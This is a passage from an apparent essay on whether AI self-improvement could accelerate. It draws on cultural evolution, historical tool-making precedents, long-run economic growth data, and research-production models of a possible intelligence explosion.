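Other laboratory results are more favourable. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared chains in which each newcomer learned from one predecessor with chains in which five newcomers could learn from five predecessors. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports markedly greater improvement in the chains of five on difficult tasks such as tying complex knots. Participants copied the best performer and added things they had learned from the next best. When the researchers instead began with a generation of experts, skill fell faster, and to a lower level, among those who had fewer people to learn from.

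That reversed experiment resembles what Henrich thought had happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones believed that its culture had slowly declined from then until Europeans arrived. Henrich thought the decline happened because the Tasmanians had lost contact with most of the people they could have learned from, so their most difficult skills fell below the break-even point.

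Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute nearly every step of this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Their most damaging objection is to Henrich's assumption that people always copy the most skilled person alive. Henrich admits that nobody always does this, but he calls the assumption cautious, because skills that decline even under ideal learning would surely decline under worse learning. Vaesen and colleagues reply that the link between population size and skill disappears in simulations where people copy the majority, or where children learn only from a parent. In the second case, an exceptional fisherman improves only his own children's fishing, however many neighbours he has. Studies of small societies suggest that learning from parents is the most common arrangement.

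They also question whether a loss of skill would make people give up a technique. A group that used to net 100 fish a day and now nets 90 might switch to simple lines, as the model assumes. But it might also practise more, trade more, eat something else or accept 90 fish, particularly if it has fewer people to feed.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 non-industrial farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools, even after allowing for the risk of food shortages. But for societies that don't produce their own food, Andersson and Read say the evidence counts against an effect of group size. The Tasmanian case made the hypothesis famous, but the Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers, the kind of society where it has the least support, so it would be better to rest the collective brain on other evidence.

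In a laboratory study, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) used a computer task that combined people with learning bots. Groups made more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time, but people's reasoning still mattered a great deal. Large, partially connected populations did best, probably because people who all see the same successes soon stop trying different things.

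### Is it an explanation?

The most serious complaint about evolutionary accounts of technology is that they only redescribe the past. Anyone can call the lamps that sold "selected" and the others "unselected", and this will be true whichever lamps sold.

In *Without Miracles*, a survey of selection theories, Gary Cziko accepts that the idea can be stated so that it is true by definition. He answers that Campbell also made a bolder claim, that blind variation and selective retention lie behind every real increase in knowledge. One clear exception would refute this claim, but an exception would be hard to establish. Campbell also held that every apparent shortcut contains blind trials at some level, so a defender can always look for them one level further down.

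Henrich's model answers the complaint of mere redescription better than Campbell's general claim does, because it makes a prediction that can be tested. It predicts that a population which loses contact with its neighbours will lose its hardest skills, and Vaesen and colleagues have argued from evidence that the model is wrong. But the quantities in such models are hard to define. Henrich defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, while others count the parts of a tool. *Complexity and technological evolution* finds only weak support for the general belief that technology grows more complex.

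Selection theories are also least developed in their account of invention, the part that matters most for self-improving AI. *Not by transmission alone* observes that most research on cultural evolution has dealt with how people pass on inventions and choose among them, not with how they come up with them. Such a theory can explain why a good training method spreads between laboratories, but it is much less useful for predicting how quickly a machine might come up with a better one.

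### From human evolution to AI

The three parallels that Genewein and colleagues draw between AI self-improvement and human evolution are not equally close.

| What improves the next AI | What it inherits | Human counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and design | Programs, chip designs | Genetic evolution | Engineers and AI can change a design quickly and on purpose |
| Data | Proofs, tools, papers, worked answers | Cultural evolution | Training can build the data into the next model |
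| Division of labour | Resources that specialisation frees | Evolution of cooperation | Few of today's AI agents are real specialists |

The cultural match is the closest. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and the network learned from the results, so the next search began from better suggestions. The program passed the best human players without any change in its underlying design, much as people learned to do calculus without any change in their genes.

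The analogy with genetic evolution is much looser. Mutations aren't directed toward improvement, and an animal can't write what it learns about its environment into its genes to produce better offspring. In AI, the genetic and cultural channels merge, because a paper describing a better training method is a cultural product that changes the design as soon as an engineer or a program implements it. Genewein and colleagues partly concede this when they describe design changes as a privileged kind of data.

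Division of labour is a way of organising work rather than passing on information. Specialists use fewer resources for the same output, and a group can reinvest the savings in growth and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, with the same general model given different instructions, and that the gains often come from doing many things at once. Henrich's equation suggests that relying on copies of one model could be a handicap. Software copies itself almost perfectly, so α is close to zero, but a million identical copies that draw the same lesson from the same experience have almost no variance, so β is close to zero too and a larger *N* adds almost nothing.

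All three matches concern what one generation hands to the next, and none supplies Campbell's consistent test. In human evolution, survival and reproduction provided a test that nobody designed, and in AlphaZero's games the rules determined who had won. General intelligence has no such rules. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem" and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to RSI. They argue that self-improvement may stall or degenerate unless methods of evaluation improve as fast as the systems they evaluate. Producing variants faster would not help, because a laboratory with a poor test would only keep the wrong ones faster.

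## Has improvement sped itself up before, and was the change gradual or sudden?

Selection can also improve the process that supplies it with variants. The capacity to produce useful inherited variation, which biologists call *evolvability*, has itself evolved. When a cell copies a gene twice by mistake, for instance, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other is free to change. Nerve growth is another example. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) describes how a developing nervous system makes too many connections and then keeps the useful ones. A mutation that lengthens a leg therefore doesn't need a second mutation to wire the longer leg correctly.

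Natural selection raised the chance that a random change would be beneficial. The loop stayed open because nothing steered selection toward that result. A gene spreads because of its present effects, regardless of how it might affect distant descendants. In the line that led to large animals, evolution came to achieve more per generation, but the generations grew longer. A bacterium can divide in twenty minutes, while an elephant needs about a decade to reach breeding age.

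A major evolutionary transition also changes what selection acts on. The cells in an animal's body mostly stopped reproducing independently, and selection came to act on the whole animal. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites the biologist Eörs Szathmáry's count of seven such transitions, most of which happened when competing units began to cooperate.

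Evolution did not speed up steadily. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 podcast interview by Patel, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led Tesla's self-driving programme, pointed to some two billion years in which bacteria developed a huge range of chemistry but never evolved into anything like an animal. Once there were animals, progress could be steady for a very long time. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) estimates that the largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years for 550 million years, so its growth rate did not increase over that period.

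The last transition on Szathmáry's list is language, which Roodman places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. In a plainer account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he worked for, he suggests that a better hand axe may once have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever first made it. Once people could explain things to each other, it could spread to anyone who listened. Writing later let an explanation outlive the person who gave it, and printing made copies cheap. People were improving the means of passing on ideas, including ideas about how to pass on ideas, but the self-improvement was incomplete because culture never redesigned the brain.

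Language took a long time to have much effect on the economy. Patel brought up an argument from the researcher Quintin Pope that people seem to have had modern minds by 60,000 years ago but began farming only about 10,000 years ago, because they first had to build up knowledge that each generation could inherit. Pope thinks this makes a sharp take-off in AI less likely, since developers already train models on that knowledge and AI can't repeat the jump humans made when they began accumulating it. Karpathy only partly agreed. He thought language models still lacked a culture of their own, and asked why one model couldn't write a book for the others.

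### Tools that make better tools

Machine tools became far more accurate between the 1770s and the 1850s, even though some of them passed on their own errors. A screw-cutting lathe copies the thread of its guide screw, errors included, onto the metal it cuts. This could have made each generation of lathes a little worse than the last, like von Neumann's machines below the critical size. In 1776 Matthew Boulton was delighted that John Wilkinson's boring machine had made a steam-engine cylinder 50 inches across that was out by no more than the thickness of an old shilling. By the 1850s Joseph Whitworth had a measuring machine that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch.

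The trick was to find ways of correcting errors without already having something perfect to compare with. Flat surfaces are the neatest case:

1. Take two metal plates, rub them together and scrape off the high spots. They will come to fit, but one may be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow.
2. Add a third plate, and keep scraping until each one fits both of the others.
3. Two domed plates can't fit each other, and neither can two hollow ones, so all three must now be flat.

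Nobody needed a flat plate to start with, which is relevant to the Evaluation Problem because it shows that a test can be stricter than anything the testers already have. But the method works because flatness has a simple geometrical definition, and it is hard to think of three rough ideas about intelligence that would correct each other as the plates did.

Machinists used machine tools to build more accurate ones, which is a simple form of recursion. But the machinists still chose what to build, worked out the corrections and did much of the scraping themselves. Better lathes improved their skills only by giving them something to practise on.

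Software has come a little closer to improving itself. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions that a computer can run. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the programming language Lisp. It was itself written in Lisp, so it could compile itself. As Yampolskiy's example showed, applying a program to itself in this way soon stops producing gains unless somebody adds new ideas. People did keep adding them, but the gains in speed were still modest. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated, not entirely seriously, that advances in compilers doubled the speed of programs every eighteen years, compared with eighteen months for hardware. Compilers helped programmers much more by freeing them from writing machine instructions by hand.

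Chip-design software is a closer precedent for AI. In the early 1970s engineers drew much of a chip's layout by hand, which nobody could do for a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Programs running on earlier chips now place the components and route the wires, though engineers still decide what the chip should do and a factory still has to make it. Chips have helped design their successors in this way for about half a century. In that time, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at roughly the same rate, while the research effort behind each doubling rose steeply. Self-improvement may have kept progress going as it got harder. If so, a technology can contribute to its own improvement for decades without visibly accelerating, and AI could do the same.

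Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, tried to make a loop like this the purpose of an organisation. In 1962 he argued that computers should help people work on complicated problems together. He later distinguished three levels of activity. A carmaker builds cars (A), improves its assembly line (B), and improves how it improves assembly lines (C). Engelbart thought organisations neglected C, although gains there would feed into A and B. He called his strategy bootstrapping, and his group used its own system to write the system's code and documents.

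The group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared screens in 1968. By the late 1970s it had lost its funding, and several of the people the loop depended on had left for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Many of the group's inventions became ordinary parts of computing. The group did not become a self-accelerating team, although it is hard to say whether the idea failed or the group just ran out of money and time.

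### Kurzweil, Erden and Karpathy

Ray Kurzweil generalized from such precedents in his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns". He argued that evolution, first in biology and then in technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next. He concluded that progress is exponential and that the rate of exponential growth itself rises. In his account, each technology eventually levels off, but another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

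His chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, shows the gaps between them shrinking toward the present. Its weakness is the choice of milestones. People remember the recent past in more detail, so a well-read monk in 1500 could have made a list that crowded toward 1500. The same problem affects earlier work by the French scholar François Meyer, whom Roodman credits with perhaps the first "law" of accelerating evolution, in 1947. The part of Meyer's data that comes from human history consists of four dates: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps are 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about two-fifths of the one before, but adding a fifth date can easily break the pattern.

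Erden also sees the singularity as a continuation, and gives a mechanism that doesn't depend on a list of dates. He uses the word loosely, for a period when major breakthroughs arrive so quickly that they transform human life within one lifetime. He argues that organisms and inventors both build new abilities by reusing parts that already work, and that a larger stock of working parts makes the next ability easier to reach. He applies the same pattern to a future AI agent. A better model of the world lets the agent act more effectively, including by building tools or altering its surroundings. These actions give it information it couldn't get before, which improves the model again.

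But Erden didn't think the AI of 2025 could do this. His main reason was that a neural network tends to lose what it learned before when it learns something new. It also can't easily reuse a skill as part of a larger one. He concluded that existing systems had no mechanism for starting the process, and that a different design, borrowing from developmental biology, might supply one.

The diagnosis may be right about a single model but not apply to how laboratories work, since they improve a model by training a successor that starts fresh and learns everything together. If so, Erden's objection is mostly about the high cost of each round and how much people have to do between rounds.

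"We've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time," Karpathy told Patel. The Industrial Revolution automated physical work, compilers automated some programming, and search engines and code editors already help engineers build the next language model. He expects AI to continue this pattern and economic growth to stay at about 2 percent a year. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and couldn't find it. The iPhone launched without an app store, and its effect was spread over the many years it took people to find uses for it.

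Patel answered that growth has been 2 percent only for the last two or three centuries, and he estimated that the Industrial Revolution raised it from 0.2 percent. He argued that AI could bring a similar rise because it would itself be labour, as if ten billion more people had arrived. Karpathy replied that computers already do work that people used to be paid for. He accused Patel of assuming a sudden jump with no precedent, and Patel said that the Industrial Revolution was the precedent. Karpathy was suspicious of the early records but said he had no strong opinion about them.

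I find Patel more persuasive here, because an appeal to history should include the years before 1800. Karpathy also agreed at one stage that growth had been "hyper-exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself rises, but then predicted that this wouldn't continue. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* calls his position indefensible, partly because he seems to deny that AI with fully general abilities will arrive at all. That seems to be the real disagreement. Karpathy said that people imagine "God in a box" when they should expect systems that can do some things and fail at others. If he is right about the systems, his growth forecast is much more reasonable.

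### What the growth record looks like

Economists have tried to measure the long acceleration directly. The usual quantity is gross world product, the value of everything that the world's people produce in a year. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long it took to double, starting from the year 0:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
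| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling on the same list took more than twenty years, and output doubled between 2000 and 2019 in Roodman's figures. So growth accelerated enormously over two millennia but has not accelerated for about fifty years.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed that population and technology sped up each other's growth. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use each inventor's ideas. For most of history, better technology meant more food, which supported more people instead of making people richer, and the larger population then had more ideas. If the growth rate doubles when the number of inventors doubles, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Kremer found that growth rates were roughly proportional to population size for most of the past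 million years.

His second test doesn't rely on the shape of one curve. It compares societies that rising seas cut off from one another, including Tasmania, which had one of the smaller populations. Among these societies, which could not have exchanged technology, those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. But there are only a handful of such cases, and they differ in much besides population. Geography could explain some of the difference. Roodman mentions Jared Diamond's suggestion that Africa's north–south orientation kept innovations from spreading.

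### Hanson's steps

Hanson thought the record looked more like a series of steps. He treated the world economy as a combination of "modes", each growing at a constant rate, with faster modes starting small and eventually taking over. His preferred model, in the version he revised in May 2000, has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode |
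|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

If a fourth mode were faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the version completed that December, Hanson (2000) says "days, not years" and calls the evidence weak. He doesn't claim to know what would cause such a mode.

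The estimate of those weeks is less precise than it looks, because it comes from three earlier ratios. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds four exponentials, and it described the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. But it needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he couldn't identify, and its estimates of the next doubling time ranged from about eighteen days to four years. His preferred model dated the start of the next mode to 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed.

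Growth in the industrial mode has also fallen short of Hanson's model. The model gave a doubling time of 6.3 years, while the observed time was about 15. Hanson reasoned that the economy was still in the middle of a slow transition and would speed up, but output then took about 19 years to double. The transition may be even slower than he thought, but a simpler explanation is that the model got the latest mode wrong.

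Hanson's description of the transitions is more useful than his forecast. He found that farming displaced hunting rather sharply because both needed the same land, while industry and agriculture helped each other and mixed for a long time. *The Great Cycle Rule*, a later restatement, holds that each transition takes much less time than the economy took to double under the old mode. The Industrial Revolution took several generations and felt gradual to the people in it, but it was sudden by this measure because the earlier economy had doubled only every nine centuries. If the same rule held for an economy that doubles every fifteen or twenty years, the next transition would fit well within one career.

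### Roodman's curve

Roodman went back to a single curve but allowed for random shocks, such as plagues, that push the economy off course. Fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, his model implies that an economy ten times larger tends to grow about three and a half times as fast. If that pattern continued, output would become infinite, with a median predicted date of 2047.

He doesn't believe this will happen, since it would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He thinks it might collapse or expand dramatically, and that AI is the most plausible cause of an expansion. Earlier projections of this type have failed. The 1960 model that predicted infinite population was wrong within a decade, as population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. The simple accelerating curve that Hanson fitted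 to world output reached infinity in 2004.

Roodman's data give mixed support for a gradual history. Plotted with both axes in powers of ten and time counted backward from 2047, they lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. To check whether his model could have predicted the Industrial Revolution, Roodman fitted it to the figures up to 1700 and simulated many continuations. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these. When he repeated the exercise for later dates, 1870 and 1913 also came out above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then had data on the earlier acceleration. The last four results, since 1990, were all low, whereas the results should have been scattered evenly if the curve were right.

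Roodman tested whether nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and concludes that it did, so the best-developed case for one smooth curve contains evidence for at least one jump. He also allows for an earlier jump by leaving data from before 10,000 BCE out of his preferred version of the model, partly because language may have changed how the economy worked. With the earlier data included, humanity in 1 million BCE had a 98 percent chance, under the model, of never taking off.

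### Why both descriptions fit

A series of sudden jumps in growth rate can closely match a smooth acceleration. In Hanson's preferred model, hunting enlarged the economy about 480-fold and farming about 190-fold before the next mode took over, and each new mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. On a graph of growth rate against the size of the economy, with both axes in powers of ten, these changes form steps about as high as they are wide. A straight line through the middle of the steps has growth rate rising in proportion to size, which is Kremer's curve.

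Distinguishing sudden steps from smooth acceleration would take many good measurements of each step, and they don't exist. Roodman's first two figures are for 10,000 and 5000 BCE. If growth suddenly tripled in 7000 BCE, they would show only the average over those five thousand years. Hanson's steps fit better than his smooth curve, which had an average error of 10 percent. But his step models have eight adjustable numbers, against two or three for a simple accelerating curve, and he had only 54 data points, so some of that improvement was to be expected.

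A smooth mechanism can also produce something that looks like a jump. Roodman simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills feed into each other. In one run, technology, capital and skills each started at 0.03117 on his scale, and the economy exploded around 1800 after a very long near-stagnation. In another, they started at 0.03107, a third of a percent lower, and the economy dwindled. The model's rules stayed the same throughout, but someone who saw only the first run might well look for a great invention around 1800 to explain the change.

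*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* started a long argument about which description is right. It tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, as Kremer thought. Roodman objected in the comments that this is too strict, because the growth rate could rise less than proportionally and still head for infinity. He accepted that it was more important to ask whether a model with occasional changes of pace does better than one without.

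### How much do we know about 10,000 BCE?

Early population figures are very poor. Historians have some ancient censuses, but most early figures are estimates of how many people a given way of life could feed. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because scholars have copied and adjusted each other's figures. The historical database that Roodman uses for margins of error gives 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

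The population data are worse for earlier periods. Hanson rejected the usual figures for the Stone Age as "forty year old speculations" and relied instead on two newer ones. One of them, half a million people sometime between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, came from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman checked the paper's arithmetic and found that 34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people per square kilometre gives 9.65 million people. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily supposed that there was a mistake. One of the two points that determine Hanson's hunting mode may therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly twenty.

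Estimates of output involve further guesswork, because for most of history they are population figures multiplied by an assumed income. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies four million people by $400 a year. For later dates without income data, he assumes income rose and fell with population. His estimates therefore show income falling slightly after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. Graphs of ancient output mostly reflect population estimates, and the figures for both depend partly on what twentieth-century scholars found plausible.

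Uncertainty in the records hardly affects the conclusion that growth accelerated. A population of four million in 10,000 BCE could not have doubled every twenty years since then, because the Earth would have run out of room. When Roodman shifted all his figures up or down by their margins of error, the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But the shape of the acceleration depends on details that nobody can recover, so Karpathy's suspicion of the records is a reason to doubt every detailed account of how growth changed before 1700, including the one in which it changed smoothly.

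More recent data are better and don't show growth accelerating. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Growth theorists assume that it rises by a constant percentage, but they found that it rises by a constant amount. Productivity that gains two points a year grows by 2 percent when it is at 100, but only 1 percent when it is at 200. On this evidence, productivity gains in the economies they studied haven't increased later gains enough to produce even exponential growth. Both sides have to explain this, since Karpathy's steady 2 percent growth is also too optimistic if productivity is additive and nothing else offsets the falling growth rate.

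### Sudden changes in single technologies

Sudden jumps are hard to detect in data on the whole economy, because it averages over so much. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds, like Kremer, that growth has tended to rise with the size of the economy. In a 2020 study, the same research group examined about three dozen trends in individual technologies, such as the speed of travel and the power of explosives, for advances worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate. It found ten clear cases, including the first nuclear weapons and the telegraph, which let messages cross the Atlantic without a ship.

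The researchers were looking for jumps, and they included many of the trends because somebody suspected one, so ten in three dozen is not an estimate of how often technologies jump. The ten cases do show that technologies can jump without a machine that improves itself.

The development of nuclear weapons was both gradual and sudden. Physicists had studied the atomic nucleus for decades, building on each other's results, and thousands of people spent several years on the bomb itself. Then, in one test, the energy released per kilogram of explosive rose by a factor of thousands, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. A chart of physicists' papers would show no break in 1945. World economic growth didn't speed up either, so a leap in one capability doesn't necessarily speed up change in general.

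### Continuing the old process could produce a jump

In Kremer's loop, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. The economy kept growing, but extra output no longer led to extra inventors at the old rate. This may be why growth stopped accelerating, although Roodman notes that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth in the leading economies then stayed so steady.

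Toward the end of their exchange, Patel suggested that AI could let output turn into ideas again. If a program can do a researcher's work, a company can spend its revenue on computers and have more researchers within months, instead of waiting twenty years for children to grow up. *A note on historical economic growth* starts from Hanson's account and raises a similar possibility, that growth may take another step if it has moved in steps before.

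Patel's argument is entirely about continuation. It relies on the oldest mechanism in the growth record and on ordinary invention, with millions of workers making products and no single moment at which everything changes. It also predicts growth of perhaps 20 percent a year, which would double the world economy in less than four years. Karpathy's claim that AI extends a very long process of self-improvement does not settle whether programs can replace inventors. If they can, the length of that process is no reason to expect its next part to be slow.

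## When does a self-improving process run away?

A loop like the one Patel described, in which output pays for more artificial inventors, can speed up, hold steady or die away. The outcome depends on how much each gain adds to the next, and most models of RSI express this with one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

Here *A* is capability, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* scales the overall pace. The returns parameter, *r*, sets how strongly capability raises that speed. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, and if *r* is above 1, it more than doubles it. The three rows of the table for Bostrom's fraction are the cases *r* = 0, 1 and 2.

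Small differences in *r* around 1 have large effects. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Change from one doubling to the next | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 15% longer | 20.2 years |
| 1 | none | 10 years |
| 1.2 | about 13% shorter | 5.8 years |

At *r* = 0.8 the system never stops improving, and its yearly gains keep growing, but they shrink as a percentage of its current capability. At *r* = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years, so the process runs away to a singularity.

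The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take 3.5 years at *r* = 0.8 and 2.6 years at *r* = 1.2, and a small error in measuring capability could hide that difference. Ord warns that these models are extremely sensitive near the borderline, while the available measurements of intelligence are rough.

### An equation for automated research

The exponent needs an explanation, and most recent models take theirs from the economist Charles Jones. In 1995 he proposed that technology improves according to

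$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much. The exponent β, which has nothing to do with the β in Henrich's model, says how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β = 0.5, the percentage growth rate halves every time technology improves fourfold.

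In Jones's model, a fixed staff can't keep up even exponential growth. Growth continues because the number of researchers keeps rising.

AI could supply those researchers. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power available for research. If AI does all of the research, labour is simply the product of the two, *L* = *CA*. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

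$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

So if *C* stays constant, *r* = 1 + λ − β. The process runs away when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Good's argument for an explosion left out such a condition.

The derivation avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but Ord points out that it describes only an explosion of labour, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He suggests treating it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That seems reasonable, provided that research by large numbers of AI systems works as the equation assumes.

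### What the estimates show

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure λ and β in several fields. They report the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research input doubles once. They also call this ratio *r*, although it isn't the exponent above. The ratio and the exponent both pass 1 when λ equals β.

Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into savings in the computing power needed for the same standard of play. They measured research input by the number of tests the project's shared testing platform completed each day. They estimated λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, a ratio of 0.825. This makes the exponent in the growth equation about 0.92, so each doubling of efficiency would take 6 percent longer than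 the last. But the standard error on the ratio is 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value of 1 or slightly more.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of the people who had published on the subject.

| Field | Median estimate of λ/β | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
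| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The intervals also understate the uncertainty. Each combines a single observation from the field with assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand, and one observation isn't enough to test whether Jones's equation fits the field.

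The estimation method can affect the result more than the field does. A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For Stockfish, dividing 55 percent a year by 23 percent gives 2.4, which is almost three times the more careful estimate and on the other side of the threshold. For productivity in the whole American economy, the same researchers found a ratio of about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out from their data that research input, as economists had measured it, had no effect.

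Later work suggests that an explosion is more likely. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, the ratio is above 1, and the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce far better ones within months, without additional computing power.

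That applies only to the software loop, one of three that Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes. In the second, AI improves the design of chips, and in the third, it increases the number of chips that factories make. The paper gives subjective estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

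Loops can also reinforce each other. The Stockfish values fall just short of the threshold when computing power is fixed. But if each doubling of efficiency also brought in enough money to buy 16 percent more computing power, the exponent would rise to 1, and any larger increase in computing power would make the process run away.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this to a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. The general condition is more useful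 than the date, which depends heavily on whether those trends hold.

### Computing power and other bottlenecks

Artificial researchers need computing power both to think and to run experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, a laboratory could have millions of artificial researchers waiting to test their ideas.

Suppose that labour and experiments contribute equally to research, so that doubling both doubles the research input but doubling labour alone raises it by only 41 percent. If the number of experiments is fixed, the ratio that determines whether growth runs away is then half of λ/β. The median for computer vision falls from 1.44 to 0.72, which is below the threshold of 1, so growth no longer runs away.

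Past data may hide this problem. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that counting researchers can miss the contribution of growing computing power for experiments. If the number of experiments grew along with the number of researchers, some of the progress credited to researchers came from computing power, and estimates based on researcher counts are too high. The Stockfish estimate instead measures input by the number of tests, which is closer to computing power than to labour, so it can't show what would happen if labour multiplied and the number of tests did not.

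However, more efficient software also lets a laboratory run more experiments with the same computing power, because training a model of a given ability takes less of it. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but much less if an idea has to work on the largest model before anyone trusts it. Forethought thinks there may be ways around both the limit on computing power and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, but nobody has yet tested them at the scale the argument requires.

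Computing power is only one possible bottleneck. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), not the Charles Jones of the equation, argues that the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He applies this to fields from cancer treatment to software design.

In Thorstad's example, a tenth of the process could not be sped up, which limited the whole process to a tenfold speedup. But the limit rises if AI takes over more of the slow part. If only a hundredth remains, the limit is a hundredfold, and if the remaining share halves every year, the limit doubles every year. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion as long as automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is then about how quickly AI could automate the last few tasks, which is hard to judge from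 the tasks it automated first.

Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. The standard models hold λ constant however large the workforce becomes, so enough researchers could in principle make any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. A robot factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes even if every engineer in the world joined the team, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before the next one can build on it.

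Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, adds a new quantity, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets people or machines divide up research and put the results back together. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is an example. His model has three outcomes:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the usual results hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
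- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A ratio below 1 still rules out an explosion from software alone in his model, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can begin with everything the others know. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain. But he notes that copies share the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks an explosion is probable. No one has measured how much extra agents help, so he suggests giving teams of AI agents of different sizes the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time, then seeing when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

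### How long each round takes

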